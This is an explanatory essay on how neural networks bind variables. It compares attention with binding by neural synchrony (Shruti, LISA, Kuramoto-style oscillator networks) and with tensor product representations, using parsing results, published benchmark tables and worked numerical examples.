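The term ½‖q‖² is the same for every i, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. This leaves exp(q·xᵢ) divided by its sum over all the vectors, which is the softmax weight apart from the scaling by √d. An attention weight can then be interpreted as the probability that a query refers to a particular entity. The result depends on choosing a prior that makes the vectors' lengths cancel, so it shows that this interpretation is consistent, but not that trained transformers work this way.

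In this view, attention computes relations from pairs of entity vectors as needed, so relations don't have their own vectors. As evidence, Henderson cites parsers that predict dependencies between words from pairs of token vectors and that achieved the best accuracy at the time.

Exchangeability is not enough to support Henderson's conclusion that transformers can generalise to unbounded structures. Shared parameters remove one obstacle to generalising, but two others remain. The vectors' position codes are not arbitrary, unlike their numbering, and a text longer than any in training may contain codes that the network has never processed. Softmax attention also becomes more diluted as the number of vectors grows.

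### Heads as typed arguments

Goyal and Bengio compare attention to a function call in programming. An attention head can select its input from a set of objects, each with a key and a value vector, so the objects become interchangeable arguments to the function that the next stage computes. The key serves as both a name and a type, and the query specifies the argument's type. For example, a function for chasing might use one head to find something that can chase and another to find something that can flee, then run the same computation on any pair the heads return.

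In this arrangement, the receiver of a selected value has no way to tell what it is a value of or where it came from. Bengio (2019) described this problem before the paper appeared, in a set of workshop slides titled *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, and proposed sending the sender's name or key along with the value, which gives a form of indirection. A standard transformer doesn't do this automatically, and its value vectors identify their source only if training has made them do so.

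Goyal and Bengio list three things that current attention lacks: discrete types, hard choices of arguments, and a way to reason about which functions and variables belong together in a given context. The first two matter because a soft attention head can return a mixture of 70% Ann and 30% Pete, while rules are meant to apply to one person or the other. A typed programming language would also reject an argument of the wrong type, but softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head returns something even when no option is suitable, unless training has set aside a position that stands for "none of these".

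They cite work in which forcing modules to communicate through discrete codes improved generalisation to unfamiliar data, and suggest that a simpler shared code makes modules easier to swap. They regard attention as a partial solution, whereas Henderson thinks the success of transformers in language suggests that the architecture is adequate.

### Segregation, representation and composition

Greff and colleagues take a broader view and divide the binding problem into three parts. Segregation forms entities from raw input, representation keeps each entity's features separate from the others' in a common format, and composition relates the entities to one another. In one of their examples, one picture shows a circle outweighing a square on a scale, and another shows a star outweighing the circle. Most people can infer that the star would outweigh the square, although neither picture shows the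 two together.

To infer from the two pictures that the star is heavier than the square, a network has to divide each picture into shapes and a scale (segregation). It must keep the circle's features separate from the square's, in a form that lets it match the circle across the pictures (representation). It then has to form heavier(circle, square) and heavier(star, circle) and apply the rule that "heavier than" is transitive (composition). "Heavier than" is a relation between two objects, so even a complete description of each object on its own would leave it out.

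Variable binding belongs mainly to composition in this scheme. Mary may love John, hit him or be shorter than him, and which of these matters may depend on the context. With five people and twenty relations between two people, there are 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 possible facts, and 2^400 possible combinations of them. A network can't have a ready-made circuit for each combination. Some sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary loves John", also need binding at more than one level.

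Greff and colleagues describe self-attention, in which a set of vectors attends to itself, as "a kind of soft variable binding" that adapts the flow of information to the input. They also note two drawbacks. The network computes every possible message between entities and then ignores most of them, and in the usual form each message depends only on its sender, which makes it harder to represent several different relations without multiple heads. Self-attention also starts from a given set of entities, so it leaves the problem of segregation unsolved.

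Results that Bengio presented in 2019 illustrate why it helps to separate representation from composition. CLOSURE is a set of seven tests that recombine familiar kinds of question about pictures of simple shapes. Two networks trained end to end did poorly on six of the seven. A network made of separate modules also did badly, even when researchers connected the modules correctly for each question. A variant whose modules passed vectors to one another, instead of larger arrays, did better. Connecting the modules correctly was therefore not enough, because the format of the data they exchanged also affected the results.

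Greff and colleagues started from the observation that neural networks in 2020 generalised less well than people. That observation is less secure now that leading language models have matched or exceeded people on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, as Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. However, these models are built mostly on transformers, which use attention, so their success doesn't count against an argument for attention. It does make it harder to argue that networks also need the other mechanisms on Goyal and Bengio's list.

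### The parsing results

If the third premise is right, a network with a single state vector should do badly on a structured task where a network with attention does well. Henderson's main evidence comes from *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014), in which Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues trained LSTMs to read a sentence and write out its grammatical tree as a string of labelled brackets, roughly `(S (NP cats) (VP chase (NP dogs)))`, where S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the network finds.

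| Network | Training text | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM without attention | 40,000 sentences parsed by hand | below 70 |
| LSTM with attention | the same 40,000 sentences | 88.3 |
| LSTM without attention | about 7 million sentences parsed by a program, plus 90,000 by hand | 90.5 |
| LSTM with attention | about 11 million sentences on which two programs agreed, plus 90,000 by hand | 92.5 |

On the small training set, attention raised the score by more than 18 points. Henderson takes this to suggest that structured representations capture real generalisations about language. But the third row contradicts the strong form of the premise, because the network without attention, when trained on about 175 times as many sentences, did as well as the program that had labelled most of those sentences. Vinyals and colleagues list no results for training sets of intermediate size, so less text might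 have been enough.

The results fit better with a remark by Goyal and Bengio, who call built-in biases "training data in disguise" and expect their advantage to shrink on very large datasets. It is hard to tell whether the advantage shrank here. The last two rows differ by two points, but the network with attention also had a larger and cleaner training set.

One might expect a single vector to fail especially on long sentences. When the maximum sentence length rose from 30 to 70 words, F1 fell by 1.7 points without attention, 0.7 with it, and 1.3 for a conventional parser. The difference attention made is in the predicted direction but small, and 70 words is far short of unbounded length.

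It is also unclear how much of the gain came from variable binding. Vinyals and colleagues found that the attention focused sharply on one word and moved through the sentence from left to right as the network wrote the tree. Because the encoder read the sentence backwards, the vector at each word also carried information about all the words after it, so these were not vectors for single entities. Henderson himself notes that the model links the sentence to its derivation but has no representation of the derivation's own structure. The experiment therefore shows the value of returning to a set of vectors, but is weaker evidence about tying fillers to roles. A good average score on newspaper text also does not show that a network could handle a new word in a new role.

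Henderson's comparison also includes his own recurrent parser from 2004, which had no attention but whose connections followed the derivation. It reached an F1 of 90.1 with the standard training data. A suitable hand-specified structure helped learning about as much as attention did.

### Necessary or helpful

Whether structured models need binding depends on how broadly binding is defined. If a network binds whenever its state distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", then every network that correctly answers questions about both sentences must bind. By that definition, the LSTM without attention did too. The superposition problem shows that networks need binding in this broad sense. The more interesting claim is that they need a reusable mechanism that accepts any filler. The parsing figures don't test that claim, and the argument for it depends on the second premise and on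 experiments with new fillers.

Neural networks can bind variables without attention. Dhayalkar lists several frameworks that do this, including tensor product representations, which multiply roles and fillers together, and networks whose connections follow an explicit graph. Greff and colleagues also describe timing codes, in which units for the same object fire together. Researchers have also found tensor product structure in ordinary recurrent networks that nobody designed to have it.

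The evidence, including the 18-point gain in parsing, best supports the view that attention is a helpful bias, which makes binding easier to learn but doesn't ensure that a network learns it. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on short programs of assignments such as `a = 3` and `b = a`. Each program ended with a question about the value of one variable. Finding that value required following a chain of assignments back one to four steps, and the program also contained other chains as distractors.

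For the first 800 training steps, the transformer got about 12% of answers right, close to chance. It then jumped to 56% by favouring numbers from the first two lines, a shortcut that ignored most of the bindings but often worked because long chains tended to begin there. Although the network had attention throughout, it used this shortcut for thousands of steps before its accuracy climbed to 99%, and eventually above 99.9%.

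Results on other artificial languages support the same conclusion. SCAN tests whether a network can translate new commands, such as "jump twice", into sequences of actions. *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (Millière, 2022) reports that small changes to transformers raised accuracy from 20% to 100% on a SCAN test with longer sequences, and from 35% to 80% on COGS, a test of interpreting sentences. The unmodified transformers also had attention, so a lack of attention can't explain their failures.

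The training tasks matter as well. Russin and colleagues treat architecture and metalearning as two routes to compositional behaviour. Metalearning trains a network on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Millière and Buckner's *The AI Compositionality Debate* describes an experiment in which a transformer with a standard architecture generalised systematically after training on a stream of different artificial tasks.

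### Relational rules without variables

The second and third premises seem weaker if a network without a special mechanism for variables can learn a rule that holds for every filler. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, tested this with equality, the relation central to Marcus's criticism. They trained a feed-forward network with one hidden layer to say whether two vectors were the same, then tested it on vectors it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 training examples.

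The paper also gives a simple solution. For two vectors a and b, the hidden units compute each component of a − b and of b − a, and set negative results to zero. The sum of their outputs is the total absolute difference between the vectors. If both vectors are (0.3, 0.8), the sum is 0. If b is (0.5, 0.1), the sum is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The rule works for any pair because it uses only the components, whatever the items are.

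Geiger and colleagues agree with Marcus that networks fail on new items when each item or property has its own unit, as in his copying network, but they attribute the failure to this way of coding items. When items are random vectors, every component is active during training, and the networks no longer fail on new items. This undermines the idea that networks need built-in symbolic operations to learn equality.

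It weakens the case for dynamic binding less, because the two items always arrive in the same two places, so the network never has to select what to compare. The same weights apply to whatever vector is in the first place, as the second premise requires. To compare the third and seventh items in a list, and then the second and ninth, the network would need either more copies of the comparison or a way to route items to it.

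Geiger and colleagues' experiment with sequences is a better counterexample. An LSTM learned the pattern ABA from 20 items and then, given a new first item, produced a different second item and repeated the first. They had it output a vector and counted the nearest item as its answer, since a standard classifier would never choose an item absent from training. The LSTM had to hold an arbitrary new filler in its state and reproduce it, which is dynamic binding in a single state vector. But it had to hold only one filler, in a fixed pattern, and it needed tens of thousands of training examples, far more than the infants in Marcus's experiment heard.

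A two-level equality task shows how sharing the rule can help. Given two pairs, the network had to say whether they had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best performance. Geiger and colleagues then took a network already trained on simple equality and used it three times, once on each pair and once on the two results. It did better than chance without further training, and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. However, they connected the three copies by hand, and acknowledge that they cannot explain how a network would learn to do so. According to the argument, attention would choose those connections for each new input.

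### Merely implementing a symbol system

Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism left defenders of neural networks with a dilemma. A network without structured representations can't explain systematicity, but a network with them merely implements a symbol system. In that case the symbols explain the systematicity, much as a chess program's code, and not the silicon it runs on, explains how it plays. On this view, attention would be an interesting way to implement variables but would add nothing to the theory of the mind.

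This objection concerns what the success of transformers would mean for theories of thought. It doesn't challenge the four premises, because someone who says that transformers work by implementing variables has accepted that they need variables.

In a talk at the Australian National University, Millière rejected the dilemma as a false dichotomy. He holds that attention lets transformers combine distributed vectors through "fuzzy variable binding", which differs from joining discrete symbols. Millière and Buckner call such systems "revisionist" rather than implementational. They argue that continuous vectors let knowledge about one item carry over to similar items, avoid searches through enormous numbers of discrete possibilities, and allow training to adjust the representations along with the rest of the network.

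A theorem gives some support to the view that transformers differ from classical systems. In a classical system, "cats chase dogs" contributes the same structure whether or not "and mice eat cheese" follows. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) proves that softmax attention over a whole input can't be strictly compositional in this way, because every position in one part of the input gives some positive weight to the positions in the other part. The paper also presents this as the reason transformers struggle on SCAN, COGS and a similar test, CFQ. That is hard to accept, since Millière and Buckner report that many transformer-based models have reached good to perfect accuracy on such tests. The paper leaves open whether the weight between parts harms what a network learns, and a very small weight may not change the answer.

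A classicist can use the same point to reply that, if the leakage makes no practical difference, the fuzzy system may just be a slightly noisy implementation of a discrete one. For the fuzziness to matter to a theory of thought, it has to have some effect, such as the confusion between similar names that matching by degree can cause. Millière and Buckner think that correct behaviour alone can't settle which kind of system a network is, and that researchers need to look at its internal workings.

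Other researchers see less at stake in this dispute. Geiger and colleagues consider it increasingly terminological, because a network without explicit symbolic operators can learn parts that play the causal role of symbols. Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that language models combine both traditions. Wu and colleagues also describe their result as a bridge between the two, and stress that their transformer learned to bind without explicit architectural support. This slightly understates the architecture's role, because they also found that the network used its residual stream as addressable memory, and attention makes that memory addressable.

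These replies leave unanswered one part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, the demand that the architecture itself guarantee systematicity. Henderson's claim that transformers can generalise in the way systematicity requires is plausible, but the architecture doesn't guarantee an ability that depends on training. The transformer in Wu and colleagues' experiment had the same architecture when it guessed from the first two lines as when it followed chains correctly.

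### Entities fixed by tokenisation

Attention selects from a set of vectors that something else must supply. In a language model, the tokeniser determines this set by splitting text into tokens. Henderson acknowledges that common tokenisers choose their pieces by statistics about strings of letters, rather than by whether the pieces help the network. "New York" may become two vectors although it names one city, and an unfamiliar word like "blicket" may be split into fragments. A transformer can change what each vector contains, but it doesn't learn how many vectors to use for its input.

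Linguists analyse an utterance at the levels of sounds, parts of words, phrases, statements and stretches of discourse, and each level has its own entities. Henderson would like networks to learn the levels as well as the entities. He is unsure that they can, because all languages seem to share the same levels, which suggests that people are born with them.

In text, attention can repair much of this. Earlier layers can copy "New" to the position of "York", so that the whole name is in one place for later layers. Greff and colleagues give the example "The old man the boat", in which "the old" is the subject and "man" is a verb. Most readers first take "the old man" as a unit and have to regroup the words when the sentence stops making sense. A tokeniser that keeps the words separate allows both groupings, and attention can favour either. Tokens smaller than the entities are therefore less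 of a problem than tokens that cut across entities or merge several into one.

Images, unlike text, have no spaces to mark where a cat ends and a dog begins. Dividing an image into a grid of square patches can split one object over many vectors and put the edges of two objects into the same vector. Several vision architectures that follow from the argument therefore also use attention for segregation, by making a small number of slots compete for the parts of an image.

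## Binding by timing and by dedicated connections

Attention separates entities by giving each its own vector, whereas binding by synchrony lets them share units and separates them in time. To represent a red square and a blue triangle, for example, the units for red and square fire together in a short pulse, then the units for blue and triangle do, and the cycle repeats. All four units are active over a full cycle, as in the superposition problem, but the timing shows which features belong together. A red triangle and a blue square would use the same units and weights with different timing.

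A unit's phase is the point in the cycle at which it fires. Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, trace the idea of binding by timing to a 1974 paper and a 1981 paper by von der Malsburg. They stress that the label marking a group must be independent of a unit's activity, because activity already carries other information, such as how red something is. Some recordings from animals' visual systems show neurons firing in synchrony, but whether brains use synchrony for binding is controversial.

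### From giving to owning

In *From Simple Associations to Systemic Reasoning*, Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990) used synchrony to build a network that applies rules. They wanted to explain how a reader of Little Red Riding Hood understands at once why the wolf waits when it hears woodcutters nearby, although a full explanation takes about eight steps of reasoning.

Their network has one node for each entity and one for each role. To represent "John gave Mary a book", the John node fires in phase with the giver node, the Mary node with the recipient node, and the book node with the given-object node. The rule "if x gives y z, then y owns z" consists of two connections, from recipient to owner and from given object to owned object. The rule has no connection from the giver node because ownership doesn't depend on who gave the book. A node that receives pulses starts to fire in the same phase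 one cycle later, so the owner node begins to fire in phase with the Mary node. Applying a further rule, that owners can sell what they own, takes another cycle.

| Phase | Entity | At the start | One cycle later | Two cycles later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | John | giver | giver | giver |
| 2 | Mary | recipient | recipient, owner | recipient, owner, possible seller |
| 3 | book | given object | given object, owned object | given object, owned object, object for sale |

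The same two connections would also mark anyone else as the owner, so one copy of the rule works for every filler. This is a counterexample to the third premise of the argument for dynamic binding, because the timing of the signals identifies the filler even though the wiring is fixed.

Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest a cycle of about 10 milliseconds, so the two steps take about 20 milliseconds. All the rules can operate in parallel, so the time depends on the length of the chain and not on the number of rules in the network. With pulses of 1 millisecond, a cycle has room for at most ten phases, or about seven if the timing is somewhat noisy. The number of phases limits the number of entities but not the number of bindings. For example, the seven bindings in the last column of the table need only three phases.

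The basic scheme has trouble with two facts that use the same relation. If John gives Mary a book and Mary gives Sue a pen, the giver node fires with both John and Mary, the recipient node with both Mary and Sue, and the given-object node with both objects. The pattern would be identical if John had given Mary the pen and Mary had given Sue the book. The superposition problem recurs at the level of whole facts, so each relation can hold only one fact at a time. Shastri and Ajjanagadde also wired the rules by hand.

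### Analogies and the limit on phases

Hummel and Holyoak's model of analogy, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), represents each person and role as a pattern over many feature units. John's pattern might include "human", "adult" and "male". For "John loves Mary", John's features fire at the same time as those of the lover role, then Mary's features fire with those of the beloved role. The two groups alternate because they inhibit each other. "Mary loves John" uses the same feature units, so John has the same code in both roles.

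Hummel and Holyoak (2003), in *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture*, give an example in which John loves Mary, Mary loves Sam, and John is jealous of Sam. In a second story, Sally loves Tom and Tom loves Cathy. As each statement in the first story fires, it activates similar parts of the second, and their model, LISA, strengthens connections between units that are active together. This maps John to Sally, Mary to Tom, and Sam to Cathy. When "John is jealous of Sam" fires, nothing in the second story matches the jealousy, so LISA recruits new units for it. These units fire with Sally and Cathy, and LISA thereby infers that Sally is jealous of Cathy. Synchrony tracks who fills which role, but the inference also relies on connections that change while the model runs.

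The number of groups that can take turns equals the length of a cycle divided by the length of each group's burst. Hummel and Holyoak estimated this number at four to six, based on recordings in cats and monkeys. They later estimated that human working memory holds about four or five role bindings, and said that LISA can hold at most two or three statements at once. John's story has three people but six role bindings, since each of its three statements has two roles. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network could let Mary fire once for both of her roles, because each role has its own node. In LISA, doing so would blend the features of "lover" and "beloved". LISA therefore has to work through larger analogies in pieces, and the order can change the answer. Its designers also had to tell it when to consider several statements together.

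Nested statements cause a further problem. In "Sam believes that John loves Mary", John and Mary have to fire at different times to keep their roles distinct, but all of "John loves Mary" has to fire with the role of what is believed. LISA can use synchrony to represent only one of these levels at a time. B. C. Love objected in 1998 that synchrony also has no direction, so firing together binds two units without showing which is the role and which is the filler. Separate nodes for roles and entities solve this in simple cases, but not when a bound structure is itself a filler.

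Hummel and Holyoak count the limits in LISA's favour because people have similar ones, though they would be a handicap for a machine that has to track ten variables. In one puzzle, people had to match three boys to three dogs using only the pattern of their unrelated properties. Six of eight students solved it within three minutes, but people seem to step through the possibilities, whereas an earlier model without a memory limit found all the matches in parallel. This is evidence for a limit on bindings, but not much evidence about whether timing causes it. Hummel and Holyoak say they aren't committed to synchrony, only to some dynamic label with a limited number of values.

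Binding may also not be enough for relational reasoning. *Beyond the binding problem*, a seminar abstract on the site World Wide, points out that some animals solve the dynamic binding problem in some domains but can't reason about relations.

### Feldman against van der Velde and de Kamps

Feldman thought that labels such as synchrony were the only way to bind new items. In his example of a granddaughter called Sonnet, the listener's brain has no existing connection between "Sonnet" and "brilliant". He concluded that models that rely on existing connections must fail, while a label can be attached to anything. His main example of a model that uses labels was Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network, by then known as Shruti.

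Van der Velde and de Kamps reject his premises that synchrony can work without existing connections and that existing connections can serve only old combinations. Their own model depends on a fixed set of connections being flexible enough to handle a new name in a new sentence, a premise Feldman rejects.

Their case against synchrony begins with an analogy to an office building at night. Someone in the street sees lights in rooms 1, 6 and 8 and may conclude that the people there are working together, but the person in room 6 can't see the other lights. A scientist who records two neurons firing together is like the observer in the street. The brain can use the coincidence only if some other neuron detects it. Detection depends on the wiring, because differences in path length can make pulses sent together arrive at different times, or pulses sent at different times arrive together.

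They also argue that Shruti needs a ready-made node for every proposition, such as "John gives Mary a book", before it can infer anything. That would rule out Sonnet. But this seems too strong for the inference described above, because in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's 1990 account, pulses pass directly from the recipient node to the owner node, and detectors for whole propositions belong to facts in long-term memory. To answer "who owns the book?" aloud, the brain would still need to pick out the name that fires in phase with "owner". One detector per name could do that, far fewer than one per proposition. So van der Velde and de Kamps are right that synchrony needs connections, but it may need fewer than they say. Shruti also needs a node for Sonnet, and synchrony doesn't explain where a node for a new name comes from.

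Their alternative is a "neural blackboard", a set of connections with gates. Each noun connects to a small set of noun nodes (N1, N2 and so on), and each verb to a set of verb nodes. To store "Tom owns a book", the network opens the gates between "Tom" and N1, "own" and V1, and "book" and N2. It then links N1 to V1 as the subject and N2 to V1 as the object. Short-term activity holds the gates open, and when it fades, the sentence is lost and the nodes become free again. The question "What does Tom own?" activates "Tom", "own" and their nodes. A control signal opens the gate from the verb to its object, and activity flows to N2 and on to "book".

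With 50,000 nouns and ten noun nodes, the network needs 500,000 gates for nouns, far fewer than the 10^20 sentences in Miller's estimate. Van der Velde and de Kamps compare this to air travel, where a few hubs connect any two airports without a direct flight between every pair. For a new name such as "Sonnet", a second blackboard binds its sounds to a spare word node, which can then enter a sentence like any other word. This works only for sounds in a familiar language, but van der Velde and de Kamps accept that restriction because people have it too.

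The biological evidence is better for a simpler kind of binding, the memory that two things occurred together. Van der Velde and de Kamps describe an experiment in which magnetic stimulation strengthened the connection between the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and part of the cortex. People were then better at remembering arbitrary pairs of faces and words. But this kind of memory doesn't assign roles to the things it pairs, so remembering that Tom and Mary were both present doesn't tell you who spoke to whom.

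Attention is more like the blackboard than synchrony, because the connections between positions exist in advance and the input determines how much information passes along each. The main differences are that attention's gates can be partly open and that it learns from data when to open them, while van der Velde and de Kamps specified their blackboard's grammar by hand.

### Networks that learn their phases

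Later researchers made synchrony trainable by replacing pulses with numbers that have a direction. In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022), each activation is a complex number, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The arrow's length gives the strength of a feature, and its direction, or phase, indicates which object the feature belongs to. The network, an autoencoder, is trained to compress a picture and reconstruct it without being told where the objects are. When arrows are added, they reinforce each other if they point the same way and cancel if they point in opposite directions. Features of the same object help predict each other, and cancelling them would make the reconstruction worse, so training tends to align their arrows.

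These networks also use a gate, which Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues (2026) write in *OrthoRF* as the average of two quantities: the length of the weighted sum of the arrows, and the weighted sum of their lengths. For example, if two arrows of lengths 1 and 0.5, each with a weight of 1, point the same way, both quantities are 1.5 and so is the average. If they point in opposite directions, the quantities are 0.5 and 1.5, and the average is 1. The longer arrow would produce the same value alone, so the shorter one is in effect disconnected, although no weight has changed.

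*Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier models of this kind could handle only simple greyscale pictures with fewer than three objects. Stanić and colleagues changed the architecture and added a training objective, and their network was the first of this kind to handle colour scenes with more than three objects. They wanted an alternative to slots, whose number and capacity the designer has to fix in advance.

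Löwe and colleagues' rotating features give each arrow more than two dimensions, which makes room for more distinct directions. Touska and colleagues' OrthoRF also pushes each object onto its own axis, using a softmax that makes the axes compete and a penalty when they overlap. The table gives results on pictures of four simple shapes. The score measures how well the network's grouping of pixels matches the true objects, ignoring the background. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The complex-valued autoencoder scored 0.69.

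| Dimensions | Rotating features | OrthoRF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 0.944 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 0.713 | 0.997 |

The OrthoRF column shows the limit on phases, with the score jumping once there are as many axes as shapes. Scores for rotating features fall more gradually when there are too few dimensions, but vary widely between training runs with 20 dimensions. OrthoRF is also better at recovering the hidden parts of overlapping shapes, scoring 0.98 on a measure of this with five dimensions, against 0.80 for rotating features. However, one axis per object is close to one slot per object, so the improvement came partly from making a phase code more like the slots it was meant to replace.

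### Artificial Kuramoto neurons

In the networks above, phases are set in a single pass through the layers. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, let them settle over time instead. They start from the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how fireflies or other oscillators fall into step:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is the speed at which it would rotate alone, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. If j is slightly ahead and Jᵢⱼ is positive, the sine is positive and i speeds up toward j. A negative Jᵢⱼ pushes the two apart. Miyato and colleagues' network, AKOrN, uses arrows of length 1 in several dimensions instead of phases. Each layer repeats a small update like this one a set number of times, and training adjusts the connections. Another layer reads out patterns that depend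 on the arrows' relative directions.

They tested it on CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects, and on two harder variants, one with unfamiliar objects and textures and the other with camouflaged objects. The scores are percentages on the same measure as before. All the comparison models in the table use slots.

| Model | CLEVRTex | Unfamiliar | Camouflaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
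| Slot Attention | 62.4 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| BO-SA | 80.5 | 86.5 | 63.7 |
| ISA-TS | 92.9 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| AKOrN | 88.5 | 87.7 | 77.0 |

AKOrN clearly beat the original Slot Attention and came first on unfamiliar scenes, while the best slot model led on the other two tests. AKOrN did less well on how closely its regions overlap the objects, scoring 59.7 on CLEVRTex against 68.7 for a slot model that scored 78.5 on grouping. Miyato and colleagues also report that AKOrN solves Sudoku puzzles, a task closer to applying rules. Most tests of these networks measure only whether they group features by object, which a network can do perfectly without representing relations such as who chases whom.

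The version of AKOrN in the table computes its connections with attention. As *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) points out, AKOrN changes the units within a layer but still relies on standard attention to pass information between tokens. That paper replaces attention with a synchronisation formula that needs no repeated updates. In *Kuramoto Attention* (2026), the tokens' states are phases, and each attention update is exactly a Kuramoto step when the attention weights are held fixed. Both papers treat synchrony and attention as compatible, which makes the old opposition between labels and connections look less sharp.

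### Why attention has been easier to scale

Synchrony networks have mostly worked on small or artificial images. Miyato and colleagues write that earlier synchrony networks struggled to scale to natural images, and that adding a large pretrained network to extract features brought only limited gains compared with slot models.

Part of the reason is the time and memory these methods need. An attention layer computes all its lookups in one parallel step, while AKOrN must finish each update before starting the next. *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) likewise starts with random phases and runs the whole network repeatedly to refine them. Rotating features avoid this repetition but need more memory, since with eight dimensions each activation is stored as eight numbers. Touska and colleagues add that a more interpretable version of the gate has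 to store many similarities between inputs and outputs.

The training signal is also less direct. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, and phases that separate the objects are only a by-product. Most of these networks then need a clustering program to turn phases into objects, and features where objects overlap often fall between clusters. Attention passes its result directly to the next layer as a vector, so training can use errors in the final answer to adjust the lookup itself.

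Neither difficulty is a proof that synchrony can't scale. Researchers have put far more work into attention, and today's hardware suits it well.

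## Tensor product representations

A tensor product representation keeps bindings separate through multiplication, rather than through timing as in synchrony, so a single block of numbers can hold them all at once. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced the method in 1987 to show how a neural network could represent symbol structures. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), Smolensky, Lee and colleagues began to extend it to inference in predicate logic.

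To bind a filler vector f to a role vector r, take their outer product, the matrix f ⊗ r with the number fᵢrⱼ in row i and column j. A structure is the sum of its bound pairs:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

To unbind role k, multiply T by a dual vector uₖ, whose dot product is 1 with rₖ and 0 with every other role. Because (f ⊗ r)u = f(r·u), only the wanted filler survives:

Tuₖ = f₁(r₁·uₖ) + f₂(r₂·uₖ) + … = fₖ

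Dual vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, as Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. Linear independence means that no role is a weighted sum of the others.

### A worked example

Let cats be (1,0), dogs (0,1), the agent role (1,1) and the patient role (1,−1). Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, cats ⊗ agent is [[1,1],[0,0]] and dogs ⊗ patient is [[0,0],[1,−1]]. They add up to [[1,1],[1,−1]]. The dual vector for the agent is (0.5,0.5), since its dot product is 1 with (1,1) and 0 with (1,−1). The dual vector for the patient is (0.5,−0.5).

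| Sentence | T | T × (0.5,0.5), the agent | T × (0.5,−0.5), the patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cats chase dogs | [[1,1],[1,−1]] | (1,0), cats | (0,1), dogs |
| dogs chase cats | [[1,−1],[1,1]] | (0,1), dogs | (1,0), cats |
| cats chase cats | [[2,0],[0,0]] | (1,0), cats | (1,0), cats |

Adding the word vectors would give (1,1) for both of the first two sentences. The third row shows that the method also handles a repeated item, as in Jackendoff's sentence about two stars.

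The unbinding vector doesn't depend on the filler. If "blicket" is (0.3,0.7), then T for "blickets chase dogs" is [[0.3,0.3],[1.7,−0.3]], and multiplying it by (0.5,0.5) returns (0.3,0.7). A network could therefore find the agent with fixed weights and one state, whatever the agent is. This is another counterexample to the third premise of the argument for dynamic binding. If the question can be about either role, the network has to compute the right unbinding vector from the question and multiply T by it, but an ordinary layer has no built-in way to multiply two activations.

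A bound pair can also be read in the other direction, from the filler to its role, which a single attention head can't do. Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" from the left by the cats vector gives the matrix's first row, (1,1), which is the agent role.

When role vectors overlap, unbinding one role can also return part of another role's filler. If the patient role is (1,0) instead, "cats chase dogs" becomes [[1,1],[1,0]], and the old unbinding vector (0.5,0.5) returns (1,0.5), which is "cats" plus half of "dogs". The two roles are linearly independent, so a correct dual vector exists, (0,1), and it returns exactly (1,0). With three roles in two dimensions, no choice of vector works. If the agent is (1,1), the patient (1,−1) and the verb (1,0), the only vector that isolates the agent from the patient is (0.5,0.5). Its dot product with the verb role is 0.5, so it returns "cats" plus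 half of "chase".

### Size and nesting

Exact unbinding needs role vectors with at least as many components as there are roles, and the number of entries in the matrix is the filler length times the role length. If every filler and every role has its own unit, f ⊗ r contains a single 1, which is equivalent to having one unit for each filler-role combination. Marcus's 128 fillers and four roles would again take 512 units. If the fillers are instead patterns over 20 units, the matrix has 80 entries, and adding a filler requires a new pattern but no new units.

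Nested sentences need larger representations. In "Bill knows that cats chase dogs", the whole matrix for "cats chase dogs" fills another role, what is known. Binding it to that role multiplies its size by the length of a role vector. With fillers of length 100 and roles of length 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, a sentence with one embedded clause takes 10,000, and a sentence with a further clause embedded inside that one takes 100,000. "Bill" bound to the role of knower takes only 1,000 numbers, so adding it to the embedded clause requires padding.

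### Compressed relatives

Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by compressing the product back to the length of the original vectors, so nesting takes no extra space. Gayler's version keeps only the diagonal of f ⊗ r, which is the component-by-component product f ⊙ r. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations use circular convolution, which adds up the entries along each diagonal of the matrix, wrapping around at the edges.

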